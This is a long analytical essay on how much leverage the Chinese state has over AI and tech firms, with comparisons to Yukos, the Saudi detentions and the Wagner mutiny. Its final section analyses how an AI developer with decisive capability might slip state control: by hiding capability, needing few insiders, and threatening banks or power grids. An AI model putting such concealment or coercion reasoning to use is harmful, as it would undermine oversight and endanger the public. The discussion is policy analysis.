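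The figures are good evidence that the state has not taken over private firms by buying them, but almost no evidence about how much leverage it has over them. Alibaba counts as private although a state body holds 1% of one of its subsidiaries, and Ant would have counted as private throughout its rectification if it had been listed. The figures exclude ByteDance and DeepSeek because neither is listed.

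### Firms that bargain, compete and ignore advice

Companies sometimes change what ministries do. The CAC's 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have set Chinese developers back by months by preventing them from training models on information from the wider internet. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that the final version applied the content controls only to output the general public could see. Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu, in a study covered in Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven*, argue that companies such as ByteDance and DeepSeek help shape AI safeguards.

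Bargaining of this kind shows that the companies have influence but are not independent, since they still needed the CAC to agree. A regulator that consults firms also gets rules they can follow. The concession does show that officials will give up some control to get better models.

Competition among the firms is stronger evidence of autonomy. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes how ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024 and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. DeepSeek later cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% permanently. Companies poach one another's researchers, and provinces fund rival firms. Lin argues that Beijing can't fully control any of this. Officials have campaigned against ruinous competition, known as "involution", so firms that keep cutting prices are going against stated policy.

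Officials have also wanted developers to use Chinese chips, but DeepSeek was still training on Nvidia chips in September 2026. Yu (2026) writes in *China's Approach to AI* that imported chips still dominate the top of the market despite official guidance. Renting Nvidia chips abroad is weak evidence of defiance, because Beijing defended the practice when Washington restricted it. Training on smuggled chips is stronger evidence, since it breaks Chinese law, but officials may be overlooking it because they want the models.

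Haiqing Yu calls the whole arrangement "managed pluralism". She draws on an official slogan in which the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. In her account, the state builds the stage by planning power stations together with data centres, moving computing to western provinces where land and electricity are cheap, guaranteeing some demand for domestic chips and training researchers. Many firms then compete on terms that the state has set.

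Angela Zhang and Alex Yang offer a similar picture in Sinica's *The Platform State*, comparing the Chinese government to Apple running its App Store. Apple doesn't write most of the apps, but it sets the rules and can remove any app. In interest.co.nz, they note that the leading AI firms are privately owned, with limited state involvement. Unlike a model of central planning, the comparison accounts for fierce competition under a powerful state.

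The idea that the state manages technology firms' success fits DeepSeek less well. Zhang and Yang suggest that the national AI fund's small voting stake ties the company to Chinese chips. But DeepSeek had tried to train on Huawei's chips in 2025, a year before the fund invested, and a hedge fund had paid for its rise. The state provided the engineers' education and the electricity, but governments also provide these in countries where nobody would call companies' success state-managed.

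### Lax years and harsh years

Chinese technology firms look more independent in some years than in others. Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides China's AI policy into four eras: minimal regulation from 2017 to early 2020, a crackdown until late 2022, looser rules to revive growth until early 2025, and the present era, which began with DeepSeek's breakthrough. Zhang attributes such swings to agencies that first neglect a problem and then overreact.

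In her account, firms have some power, but only as a group. Excessive regulation reduces jobs and growth, and the leadership then tells its agencies to stop. This is close to Lindblom's argument. No single company can rely on this protection, because the economy can recover without that company.

Asia Society's *Can China Reconcile Private-Sector Vitality with State-Led Innovation?* interprets the present easing as Xi's attempt at a lasting balance between private energy and Party control, rather than as one swing of a pendulum. The record supports this in one respect, since officials relaxed their treatment of firms after 2022 but kept the licences, golden shares and security reviews they had acquired. They would therefore begin any new crackdown with more tools than they had at the start of the last one.

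### What a police contract does for an AI company

A state can bind a firm to it by buying its products as well as by punishing it. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition, which Chinese police buy to identify and track people. They examined whether unrest leads police to buy more of it, whether the technology reduces unrest, and whether the companies that sell it become more innovative.

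They combined several sets of data:

- 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020;
- nearly 3 million government purchase contracts from 2013 to 2019, of which 28,023 were for public security and went to AI firms;
- the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition firms, 1,095 of which had won at least one public security contract;
- 176 export deals.

For each prefecture (a district usually centred on one city), they estimated

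purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between prefectures, and the quarter effect removes nationwide changes. The controls include local income and government revenue. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

Something else might cause both unrest and police purchases, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to estimate the effect of one on the other. Storms and rain affect the likelihood of a local protest on days when people are protesting elsewhere in China, and they have no other obvious reason to affect what police buy. This method gave a larger effect, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. They also found that weather that usually stirs up unrest had less effect on it in prefectures whose police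 already had more facial-recognition technology. Similar technology bought by other public bodies made no such difference.

Beraja and colleagues looked at each firm's first police contract from a prefecture with above-average unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, the firms had each produced about ten more software products than would otherwise be expected, an increase of 48.6%. They produced more commercial software as well as more government software, and were three times as likely to begin exporting, though from a low base. They also did better than firms that had won contracts from bodies such as hospitals and schools in the same places.

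Police contracts can benefit a firm by paying for engineers and computers that it can also use for other customers. They may also give the firm data. A contract signed in Heilongjiang province in August 2018 called for a system covering at least 30 million people, and software trained on that many faces can also recognise shoppers.

Government data may matter less than this suggests. Cheng (2025) finds that legal and institutional limits restrict how the Chinese government shares data, and that AI firms often have reasons to prefer data from elsewhere. Beraja and colleagues also count software releases, which they describe as mostly small inventions. Their study ends before the platform campaign and covers a product with an obvious police use. The police have much less need for a video app or a coding model, so the results may not extend to ByteDance or Moonshot.

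### Contracts or fear

The condition q × D > G describes a state customer's leverage over a firm, where D is the contracts the firm would lose. The customer sees what it buys and decides whether to renew, so q is high. It can also switch suppliers easily, which makes its threat to end the contracts credible.

Two hypothetical firms each earn 3 billion yuan a year, and officials ask each to drop a foreign customer worth 1 billion. The first, a surveillance firm, earns 2 billion from the police and thinks it has a 90% chance of losing that if it refuses. Its expected loss is 1.8 billion, more than the customer is worth, so it complies. The second, a video app, earns only 0.1 billion from government, so officials have to threaten its licence instead. If it sees a 50% chance of losing all its revenue, its expected loss is 1.5 billion and it also complies.

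Companies that sell mainly to the state are tied to it more by contracts than by fear. Fear matters more for the big platforms and the frontier AI developers, because their money comes mostly from consumers, businesses and investors. Cheng finds that local governments rely more on financial support than on coercion to align AI firms with national goals. That finding fits the smaller firms, which need the money. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to innovation at private firms, with state support helping.

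Contracts also reward obedience directly, which fear does not. A founder who obeys out of fear can still worry that officials will punish him anyway. Beraja and colleagues suggest that an autocrat who keeps needing a firm's technology can more credibly promise not to seize the firm. But this promise protects the technology better than the founder, because officials who need a firm's cameras can replace its owner and keep buying them.

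A police contract makes a firm dependent on the police, but in Emerson's terms that dependence can weaken over time if the firm uses the money to win other customers, such as shops and foreign buyers. Washington worked against this in October 2019, when it restricted American technology sales to several Chinese surveillance and facial-recognition firms, including Megvii and SenseTime, leaving them more reliant on Chinese suppliers and customers.

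A contract with the police gives officials little control over what a founder says about politics, unless they make silence a condition of renewal. But fear can keep a founder quiet on any subject, including ones nobody has mentioned.

### Products, strategy and politics

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several freedoms.

| Kind of independence | The test | What the evidence supports |
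|---|---|---|
| Products | Can the firm decide what to build and what to charge? | Broad freedom within the content rules |
| Strategy | Can it decide who invests, who controls it, where it lists and to whom it sells itself? | Freedom until the leadership objects |
| Politics | Can it openly oppose the Party and keep its leaders? | No sign of it among the large firms |

Chinese firms have the most independence over their products. The price wars, the poaching and the spread of competing models would be hard to explain if officials were making the decisions. But this independence is limited, since the licence for a public chatbot covers what the model may say, and regulators shut down ByteDance's joke app.

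Firms have a mixed record of independence on strategy. DeepSeek gave no voting rights to state investors in its second funding round, and Alibaba chose its own AI spending. But Ant could not go public, Didi was heavily penalized for listing in New York, and Meta had to give up Manus. Firms seem free to make large decisions unless these affect finance, data or control of a technology the leadership wants to keep in China, and they cannot always know beforehand which decisions will.

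Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo, interviewed in *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China* (Hendrix, 2026), make the strongest claim for the firms' political weight. They call the system "popular corporatism", in which the state needs companies such as Tencent and Alibaba as partners, and users influence both the state and the companies. However, they collected most of their data before the pandemic, and so before the state cracked down on Alibaba. Firms that the state needs can bargain over how to carry out a policy, but since Jack Ma's speech no large firm has publicly opposed one and kept its founder in charge.

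Firms that resisted the state are better evidence of how independent Chinese firms are than firms that stayed silent, because some silent founders may agree with the Party rather than fear it. The resisters' success depended on whom they resisted. A firm can often hold out against a ministry, at least until that ministry persuades the leadership to take its side. Until the leadership backed the regulators, for example, Ant withheld its credit data from the bureau that the central bank had licensed.

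## How Russia and Saudi Arabia subdued their richest businessmen

In 1990s Russia, a few bankers attacked ministers in public and stayed in business. Vladimir Putin ended this after 2000, most visibly by breaking up the country's largest private oil company. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman locked princes and tycoons in a hotel until they signed over property. Both men used harsher methods than the Party did against Ant.

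### When the bankers won

The Russian government was short of money in 1995, so it borrowed from the country's new private banks and pledged shares in state companies as security. It did not repay the loans, and the banks sold the shares, mostly to themselves. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, got control of the oil company Yukos for about $300 million, a small fraction of Yukos's stock market value two years later.

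Early in 1996 President Boris Yeltsin looked likely to lose that summer's election to a Communist who might have reversed these sales. The bankers financed his campaign. Two of them, Boris Berezovsky and Vladimir Gusinsky, controlled major television channels, which supported him heavily. Yeltsin won, and within months he gave Berezovsky a post on the Security Council and made another banker, Vladimir Potanin, a deputy prime minister. Berezovsky boasted to the Financial Times that seven bankers controlled half the economy.

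In Emerson's terms, Yeltsin depended on the bankers for money and airtime that he could not get elsewhere. But they helped him in 1996, so that year alone doesn't show that they were a rival power. Their conduct in 1997 is better evidence. The government sold a quarter of the telephone company Svyazinvest to Potanin's group, which had outbid Gusinsky's. Gusinsky's and Berezovsky's media then attacked the minister in charge, Anatoly Chubais, for months, and he lost the finance ministry over a $90,000 book advance from a publisher linked to Potanin. Berezovsky lost his government post too, but he and Gusinsky kept their companies and their channels.

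The bankers had this power because the president needed votes, the treasury was empty and television was privately controlled, none of which is true in China.

### How Putin broke up Yukos

Most of the oligarchs supported Putin for president in 2000 because he promised law and order, according to *Dictators and Oligarchs* (Guriev and Sonin, 2007). Putin moved first against the two who owned television channels, Gusinsky and Berezovsky. Prosecutors jailed Gusinsky for three days in June 2000, and he agreed to sell his media company to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom and left Russia. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that officials had used his detention to make him agree to the sale. Berezovsky had left the country by the end of the year.

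In July 2000 Putin met about twenty businessmen in the Kremlin. He reportedly offered to leave their privatised companies alone if they stayed out of politics. Nobody published the terms, so Putin could decide when someone had broken them.

Khodorkovsky, by then Russia's richest man, gave money to two liberal parties before the 2003 parliamentary election, while other Yukos shareholders backed Communist candidates. Deputies friendly to Yukos resisted higher oil taxes. At a televised meeting in February 2003, he suggested to Putin that the state oil company Rosneft had overpaid for a smaller firm, hinting at corruption.

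His business plans threatened state control more directly. The state company Transneft owned nearly all of Russia's main oil pipelines, so it could limit how much any producer exported. Yukos wanted its own pipeline to China and, with other companies, one to the Arctic port of Murmansk. It was also discussing the sale of a large stake to ExxonMobil or Chevron. These plans would have given Yukos export routes that Transneft did not control and an American shareholder whose government might object if Russia seized the company.

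On 25 October 2003 armed agents boarded Khodorkovsky's plane in Siberia and arrested him. He spent more than ten years in prison. After his arrest, tax officials claimed that Yukos had evaded tax by selling its oil cheaply to its own trading companies in low-tax regions, which resold it at full price. By the end of 2004 they were demanding more than $20 billion. A court had frozen the company's assets, so it could not easily sell anything to pay.

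In December 2004 the state auctioned Yuganskneftegaz, which pumped about 60% of Yukos's oil. Gazprom was expected to win, but Yukos had filed for bankruptcy in Houston, and a judge there barred Gazprom and its Western banks from taking part. An unknown company registered in the provincial city of Tver won instead, for about $9.4 billion, and state-owned Rosneft bought that company within days. The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026) puts the discount at over 60%, which implies the unit was worth more than $23 billion, although several valuations at the time were lower. A Russian court declared Yukos bankrupt in August 2006, and Rosneft bought most of what remained.

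The tax case against Yukos had some substance. The arbitrators who later ruled against Russia cut the compensation by a quarter because of how Yukos had used the low-tax regions. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found violations in how officials had assessed and collected the taxes, but not enough proof that their motive was political. But other oil companies that had used similar schemes faced far smaller claims, and officials sold Yukos's most valuable unit first when they could have started with lesser assets.

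### Two decades of litigation

In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay three former majority shareholders $50 billion for expropriating Yukos. Russia fought the award in the Dutch courts for a decade. An appeal court upheld it in 2020, but the next year the Supreme Court sent the case back solely over an allegation of fraud by the shareholders, according to the court's *Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal’s Judgement in arbitration case Yukos*. The Amsterdam court rejected the allegation. Russia lost its last Dutch appeal on 17 October 2025, by which time it owed over $65 billion with interest, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025).

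Collecting the money has been much harder. In March 2026 a London judge, Robert Bright, allowed the shareholders to pursue Russian assets in Britain. Russia had argued that they acquired Yukos corruptly, and Bright replied that such litigation "is not a moral beauty contest", according to Mondaq's *Latest Development In The USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga*. Russia has appealed, and in October the Court of Appeal made it put up nearly £1 million in security in case it lost and refused to pay (Simson 2026, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). In November an American judge paused the shareholders' case in the United States (Dreid 2026, *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit*).

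So far the shareholders have recovered about $1.9 million, mostly by selling vodka trademarks, according to The Moscow Times. That is about three cents for every $1,000 they are owed.

### The Ritz-Carlton detentions

On 4 November 2017 King Salman created an anti-corruption committee under his son, the crown prince. It could issue arrest warrants, ban travel and freeze accounts, Saudi Gazette (2017) reported. Within hours the committee had ordered the arrest of 11 princes and 38 other people, according to OCCRP's *Saudi Princes Detained in Corruption Crackdown* (2017). The number later passed 200, and officials held many of those arrested in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel.

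They included Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, the country's best-known investor; Waleed al-Ibrahim, who founded the television group MBC; and Bakr bin Laden, chairman of the country's biggest construction company. The most dangerous to the crown prince was probably Prince Miteb, a son of the previous king, who had commanded the National Guard, an armed force separate from the army.

Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2019) reports that detainees gave up assets in exchange for their freedom outside any legal process. It cites a New York Times report that 17 detainees needed hospital treatment for physical abuse and that one, an aide to a prince, died in custody. Reuters' *As a Saudi Prince Rose, the Bin Laden Business Empire Crumbled* reports that the authorities also brought in a notary to change the power of attorney over detainees' assets.

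Martin (2026), in *Saudi Arabia ramps up anti-corruption drive*, concludes that the detentions began partly as a way to neutralise other centres of power, although corruption was certainly widespread and the anti-corruption agency still makes arrests at every level. The crown prince has called talk of a power grab "ludicrous", as the BBC's *Saudi anti-corruption drive generates $106bn in settlements* reported. The choice of Miteb supports Martin's conclusion, since a new heir has more to fear from a prince with his own soldiers than from a dishonest contractor.

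### How much money the state got

The Saudi Royal Court's *A Statement by the Royal Court* (January 2019) put the proceeds at more than 400 billion riyals ($107 billion) in property, companies, cash and other assets. It reported that the committee had summoned 381 people and settled with 87 of them. The prosecutor had refused to settle with 56, and eight others had refused to settle.

A month earlier the finance minister had given a much smaller figure for the money collected in 2018, just over 50 billion riyals, according to Kalin, Rashad and Khalid (2018). He expected a similar amount in 2019, Gulf Business reported. Both figures may be accurate, because the state can take years to sell land and companies. But the $107 billion total is still hard to believe, because it averages over $1.2 billion for each of 87 people, and Forbes had listed only ten Saudi billionaires. Forbes dropped all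 ten from its next list because it could not find out what they had handed over, according to Verdict. It may have missed hidden royal fortunes, or officials may have valued the assets generously.

Saudi officials disclosed almost nothing about individual settlements, though one said Miteb had paid more than $1 billion. Alwaleed called his settlement a "confirmed understanding" and insisted he was innocent, while officials said he had admitted violations, according to The National.

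### What happened to the companies

SAMA, the Saudi central bank, said it had frozen the detainees' personal accounts but left their companies' accounts open. Most of the businesses therefore kept running, but under different owners.

The Saudi Binladin Group suffered most. Six people told Reuters that the prince had asked Bakr bin Laden for a stake in 2015 and that Bakr had hesitated, but a senior official denied this. Later that year, one of the company's cranes collapsed in Mecca and killed 107 people. The government stopped giving the company contracts and barred its executives from travelling. State payments dried up, and the company stopped paying tens of thousands of workers. As the group's main customer, the state had great power over it before arresting anyone.

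In April 2018 Bakr and two brothers transferred their 36.2% to a company owned by the finance ministry, and a committee led by state appointees took over management from the powerful family. The ministry lent the group 11 billion riyals the same month, but the group could not pay its debts. By the end of 2025 it owed the ministry about 23.3 billion riyals, and the ministry converted the debt into an 86% stake, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Finance Ministry takes 86% stake in Binladin Group after debt settlement* (2025).

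Al-Ibrahim spent 83 days in detention and lost a controlling stake in MBC. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund bought that stake from the finance ministry in September 2025 for $2 billion, according to Semafor's *Saudi’s PIF takes stake in Middle East media giant* (2025). Alwaleed kept control of his investment company, Kingdom Holding, and sold about 17% of it to the same fund in 2022.

### How Ant's case differs

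| | Yukos | Ritz-Carlton detainees | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The owner financed parties and planned export routes outside state control | A new heir moved against princes and tycoons with power of their own | Jack Ma attacked regulators who already worried about Ant's lending |
| What the owner lost | His company and ten years of freedom | Shares, homes and cash | Control, but not his claim on profits |
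| Courts | Russian judges approved the state's claims; foreign judges ordered compensation | No public trials | No court case |
| Measured effect on investment | Small and brief | Impossible to separate from other causes | Less venture capital for platforms |

The Party could safely let Ma keep his money because regulators could already change Ant's business without his consent. But China has been as harsh as Russia with some financiers. Regulators took over the insurer Anbang in 2018, and a court sentenced its chairman, Wu Xiaohui, to 18 years in prison for fraud. Xiao Jianhua, who ran the investment group Tomorrow, disappeared from a Hong Kong hotel in 2017 and was sentenced to 13 years in prison in 2022. Neither man ran a technology company, and officials may have had less use for their skills.

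The effect on investment is harder to compare. Russia's central bank recorded net private outflows of about $2 billion in 2003 and $9 billion in 2004, but by 2006 about $40 billion was flowing in as oil prices rose. Growth in Russian oil output fell from about 9% in 2004 to under 3% in 2005. The Yukos affair was probably not the only cause, since higher taxes and ageing wells could explain some of the slowdown.

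The Saudi figures for 2017 are weak evidence that the detentions drove money out of the country. Foreign direct investment fell from $7.5 billion in 2016 to $1.4 billion in 2017, according to UN data reported by Zawya. But the detentions began only in November 2017, and MEED's *Saudi Arabia's FDI windfall draws to a close* (2018) attributes the fall to loans and sales by foreign companies, such as Shell's sale of its half of a petrochemicals firm. Middle East Eye's *Money flees Saudi Arabia at rapid pace* reports an estimate that up to $64 billion left the country in 2017, but the estimate uses data that stop in September, before the detentions.

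JPMorgan expected capital outflows from Saudi Arabia to rise 13% to $90 billion in 2018, but Bloomberg's *Saudi Money Lost Faith in Prince Long Before Khashoggi's Murder* points out that this figure includes the state's own investments abroad. The article also quotes a person who thought private capital flight had probably fallen because people were afraid of drawing attention. A crackdown can make owners want to move their money abroad but too afraid to do it. In China, capital controls also keep money in the country, so the damage is more likely to appear as projects that founders never start.

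### Why tycoons accept a ruler who can ruin them

Guriev and Sonin modeled the Russian case. In their model, each of two tycoons can either produce or use bribed judges and officials to grab the other's assets. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that each earns 5 if both produce and 3 if both grab. If only one grabs, he gets 8 and the other gets 1. Whatever the other does, each tycoon earns more by grabbing, so both grab and end up with 3.

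They can appoint a ruler to stop the grabbing, which costs him 1. The gain to everyone together is

Δ = (5 + 5) − (3 + 3) − 1 = 3

Either tycoon can overthrow a weak ruler alone, so such a ruler cannot stop either one from grabbing. A strong ruler falls only if both tycoons turn on him. He can therefore stop the grabbing, but he needs to please only one of them and can take everything from the other. If changing rulers costs nothing, the tycoons prefer a strong ruler only when

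Δ > r × (1 − β) / β

where r is what each gets when both grab, here 3, and β is the chance that one of the tycoons, instead of the ruler, gets to set the terms of their bargain. With these numbers they choose a strong ruler only if β is above a half. At β = 0.25 the gain would have to exceed 9.

Tycoons also cannot easily undo the choice of a strong ruler. If one of two tycoons moves against him, he offers the other a share to stay loyal, and the other does better by accepting. Three of Berezovsky's seven bankers had reason to keep quiet, given what happened to the other four. Guriev and Sonin note that one had lost influence before Putin took office, two went into exile and one went to prison.

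The model fits China only in part, because tycoons did not put the Party in power. Guriev and Sonin call a ruler "very strong" if all the tycoons together cannot remove him, and the Party is closer to that kind of ruler. The Party still benefits when companies fail to unite.

Rithmire's *Precarious Ties* (2023) compares China with Malaysia and with Indonesia under Suharto to explain why some tycoons and officials ruin each other. In what she calls mutual alignment, the rulers give businessmen reasons to invest in the country's growth. In mutual endangerment, corrupt deals bind the two sides together, and each could bring the other down. Businessmen then have reason to move money abroad while they still have protectors. She traces the difference to how much the two sides trusted each other when the regime began and to how the regime opened up its financial system. Her account fits Anbang and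 the Saudi contractors, who depended on earlier kings, better than it fits DeepSeek, which grew without much official patronage.

### Why a ruler may prefer a less able manager

A ruler who takes a company from its owner has to choose someone to run it. Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and their Viziers*, argue that insecure rulers choose mediocre people because able ones are better at judging which plots will succeed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a third of plotters are strong enough to win, and that an official who joins a plot gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 20 if it fails. An official who cannot tell strong plotters from weak ones would lose 10 on average by joining, so he stays loyal. An able official joins only the strong plotters and gains 10 each time. The ruler cannot deter him with threats of punishment, because the plots he joins remove the ruler from power.

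One of them later called this a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), meaning that it explains a mechanism but cannot forecast. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin find that repression makes the problem worse, because a ruler who has repressed people has more to lose if he falls and so values loyalty even more.

Igor Sechin, a longtime Putin aide with no background in oil, was Rosneft's chairman when it took the Yukos oilfields. The new head of the Saudi Binladin Group reported to the royal court. Both choices fit the theory, but any new owner would want managers who answered to him. Ant fits less well, because the executives who ran it under Ma stayed on after he gave up control.

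### A businessman with an army

Yevgeny Prigozhin made his money from catering, including state contracts, and ran the Wagner Group, a private army that fought for Russia in Ukraine, Syria and Africa. By 2023 he had tens of thousands of fighters, many recruited from prisons, and they had captured the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. He complained for months that the defence ministry was withholding shells from his troops.

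In June 2023 the ministry told all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, and Putin supported the order. Prigozhin refused. On 24 June his men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don without a fight, and an armoured column drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, shooting down several aircraft on the way. Putin called the mutiny treason. Prigozhin turned back that evening after President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus brokered a deal that let him go free.

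Putin then disclosed that the state had paid Wagner about 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, in a year. Wagner gave up its heavy weapons in July, and many of its fighters later joined units under the Defence Ministry. On 23 August Prigozhin died with nine others when his plane crashed north of Moscow. American officials suspected an explosion on board, and the Kremlin denied any part in it.

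Wagner was able to defy Russia's rulers, but its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, survived for only two months after the mutiny. Wagner relied on the state for pay, shells and recruits, so it could not have fought for long, but this dependence did not prevent the mutiny. Dependence deters only if obedience is safer than defiance, and Prigozhin would have lost his army to the contracts whether or not he rebelled. His weapons also made him risky to punish at first, which is probably why Putin bargained with him before the plane crash that killed him, as he had not done with Khodorkovsky.

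We can't tell from a single case why Prigozhin stopped. He may have run short of supplies, expected army units to join him that never did, or believed Lukashenko's promise. Much of the Russian army was at the front in Ukraine, so he might not have got as far in peacetime. Gehlbach, a political scientist, is working with two colleagues on a model in which a subordinate can try to replace the ruler by a coup, but Wagner's one march is not enough evidence to judge how long an armed company would last if it could pay and supply itself.

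## Would the leverage survive decisive AI capability?

Prigozhin could march towards Moscow because he had his own weapons, even though the state paid his men and supplied their shells. An AI developer could in theory become better armed than Wagner and less dependent on the state. No company today has a decisive AI capability, meaning AI that would let its holder overcome or do without the state's main means of coercion. But all the Party's levers over Chinese developers ultimately depend on its ability to send police to their offices, and a decisive capability would put that ability in doubt.

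### The argument that the Party would lose its leverage

1. A Chinese developer builds a decisive AI capability.
2. It can use this capability without chips, electricity, buildings or staff that the state can take away.
3. Officials do not find out in time, or they find out and cannot seize it.
4. The people inside the company go along with its leaders.
5. Officials then have no punishment that would cost the company more than it gains by defying them, so their leverage is gone.

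In the condition q × D > G, a decisive capability would raise G, the gain from defiance, far above the profit on any product. D would be smaller for a company that did not need the state's supplies, and q would be smaller for one that kept the capability secret. If the company could also retaliate, punishing it might do the state more harm than its obedience is worth, and C < B would fail too.

The premises are not independent. AI strong enough to frighten a government could probably also do much of the staff's work, so the company's leaders would need fewer people to agree. Multiplying separate estimates of each premise's probability therefore understates the chance that all of them hold.

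### Could one company get that far ahead?

A capability gives a company power over the state only if the state cannot get something similar, and for now officials facing a defiant DeepSeek could turn to Moonshot or Alibaba. DeepSeek also publishes its weights, which gives the police the same model the company has. A developer that wanted an advantage over the state would have to stop publishing its best work, and the change would be obvious, although companies also withhold work for commercial reasons.

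Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that training large models gives no lasting advantage, because competitors copy the methods and openly available models catch up. If he is right, no developer would keep a decisive lead for long. But his preprint dates from March 2026, and in November the gap between the best American and Chinese models on some tests was wide enough to cast doubt on his claim that open models had reached the frontier.

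Supporters of the argument reply that AI could speed up AI research, so a small lead would grow. In a simple model,

lead after t months = L + (m − 1) × t

where L is today's lead in months and m is how many times faster the leader's research runs than its competitors'. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a fictional but detailed forecast, imagine a coding model that makes its developer's progress on algorithms 50% faster. If all of a developer's research sped up that much, and its competitors' did not, a lead of three months would become 3 + 0.5 × 12 = 9 months after a year. At five times the speed it would become 51 months.

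The model assumes that competitors never get similar tools and that chips do not limit research. Both assumptions are doubtful in China, where developers are short of chips and the state decides who may import them. A runaway lead is more likely to emerge first in the United States, in which case Beijing would see it happen before any Chinese company could repeat it.

In 2026, the AI capability closest to being decisive is finding flaws in software. Some of the organisations that tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos models reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic did not publish how serious the flaws were or how many had been repaired. A company with such a tool could do great damage, but the police could still arrest its founder.

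### Could it do without the state?

A large model needs a data centre, and a data centre in China normally buys its electricity from a state-owned grid company. Officials can cut the power without knowing anything about AI. They can also lock the building and detain the staff. On these facts, officials could still do enormous damage to an AI firm, however capable its model is.

The company could run the model abroad, within US limits on rented computing, but Beijing would then lose some of its leverage over the company and the country hosting the computers would gain some.

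A better reply is that a company doesn't need to survive without the state if it can make the state afraid to touch it. A developer able to disable banks or power stations might threaten to do so if police came to arrest its founder. But the founder would have to carry out this threat in the country where he lives, and he would still be arrested afterwards. Nuclear powers can deter each other partly because each has its own territory and army, and a founder has neither. Officials might still bargain with him rather than test whether he would carry out the threat, as Putin did with Prigozhin for a while.

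A founder would need physical force to protect himself. That would take factories, suppliers, land and a great many drones or robots. Officials could see all of these, and he would have to buy most of them from companies that also fear the state. The premise that he could protect himself is therefore the weakest part of the argument today. It would become stronger if the army and police came to rely on machines that run the company's software, but the state would have created that danger through its own purchases.

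### Would officials know in time?

It is much more plausible that officials would find out late, because they would not learn what an unreleased model can do from the CAC's register, the state's stake in DeepSeek, or an application for imported chips.

This ignorance hardly matters in ordinary disputes. The condition q × D > G can be rearranged as

q > G / D

Suppose, with invented figures, that officials can impose a loss of 100 on a company. If the company would gain 2 by launching a forbidden product, officials need only a 2% chance of catching and punishing it to deter the launch. If it would gain 90 by defying the state altogether, they need a 90% chance. If officials have a 60% chance of noticing in time and a 90% chance of acting once they notice, their overall chance of punishing the company is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. That is easily enough to deter the forbidden product but too low to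 deter open defiance.

However, a founder's expected gain from a decisive capability, G, is the prize multiplied by his chance of winning it. A founder who has never tested his model against an army should think that chance is low, and this doubt would deter him from challenging the Party even when officials are poorly informed.

Officials might also learn more than their formal powers suggest. Large training runs occupy thousands of chips for months, and engineers move between laboratories and talk. A purported transcript of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors spread online within two months. But that meeting was with outsiders, and a company hiding something dangerous would be more careful.

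### Would the staff go along?

The more people a plan needs, the harder it is to keep secret. If each of n insiders has a chance p of telling officials, and each decides independently, the chance that nobody tells is

(1 − p)^n

If 20 insiders each had a 5% chance of revealing the secret, it would hold only about 36% of the time. If AI did most of the work and the founder needed only three people, it would hold about 86% of the time. The real chances would differ, because a founder would choose people he trusted and frightened people influence one another. But automated research still matters to the argument even if it doesn't produce better weapons, because fewer people would need to know the secret.

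Engineers at Chinese laboratories also have families and property in China, and many probably belong to the Party. They would risk prison for a share of a founder's power. The founder may not want to rule, and no public evidence suggests that Liang or any other Chinese founder does. A founder content with money and interesting work has a small G, however capable his model is. But over several decades there will be many founders, and the argument requires only one who is unusually ambitious or expects to be arrested anyway.

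### Would the state act first?

Officials have the most leverage over a developer just before it becomes able to resist. If they expect taking control to get harder with every new model, they should act early. They could do so without nationalising the company, as they did when they pushed Jack Ma to give up control of Ant but left its managers and most of its business in place.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a harsher version. In their scenario, the general secretary distrusts software companies until the middle of 2026, when officials persuade him that China can no longer ignore the race to build AI as capable as people. He then begins to nationalise AI research:

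- Officials make the companies share information with one another.
- Over about a year, the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent, a fictional company that stands for China's leading laboratories.
- The state builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with guarded housing and offices for the researchers.
- Nearly half of China's AI computing power works for the collective.

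AI 2027's online summary puts the site's share of the world's AI computing power at 10%, about the same as one leading American lab's.

Events in 2026 did not follow the scenario. That June, DeepSeek took its first outside money and Liang kept almost all the votes. In July officials let several competing companies buy Nvidia chips, and no national merger followed. The scenario was closer on the technology. It put DeepCent about six months behind the American leader, and most estimates now put Chinese laboratories six to nine months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues warned that much of their account was guesswork, so the missed date is weak evidence of whether Beijing would nationalise the laboratories if it became more alarmed.

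In the scenario, the leadership acts out of fear of the United States and gains control over its own companies as a side effect. That fear would also limit how harshly it acted, because a clumsy takeover could drive away talent and widen the gap with the United States. The eras that the Carnegie Endowment identifies fit this reasoning, since Beijing cracked down when its technology companies seemed strong. If the pattern holds, a Chinese laboratory should expect tighter control once it takes the lead.

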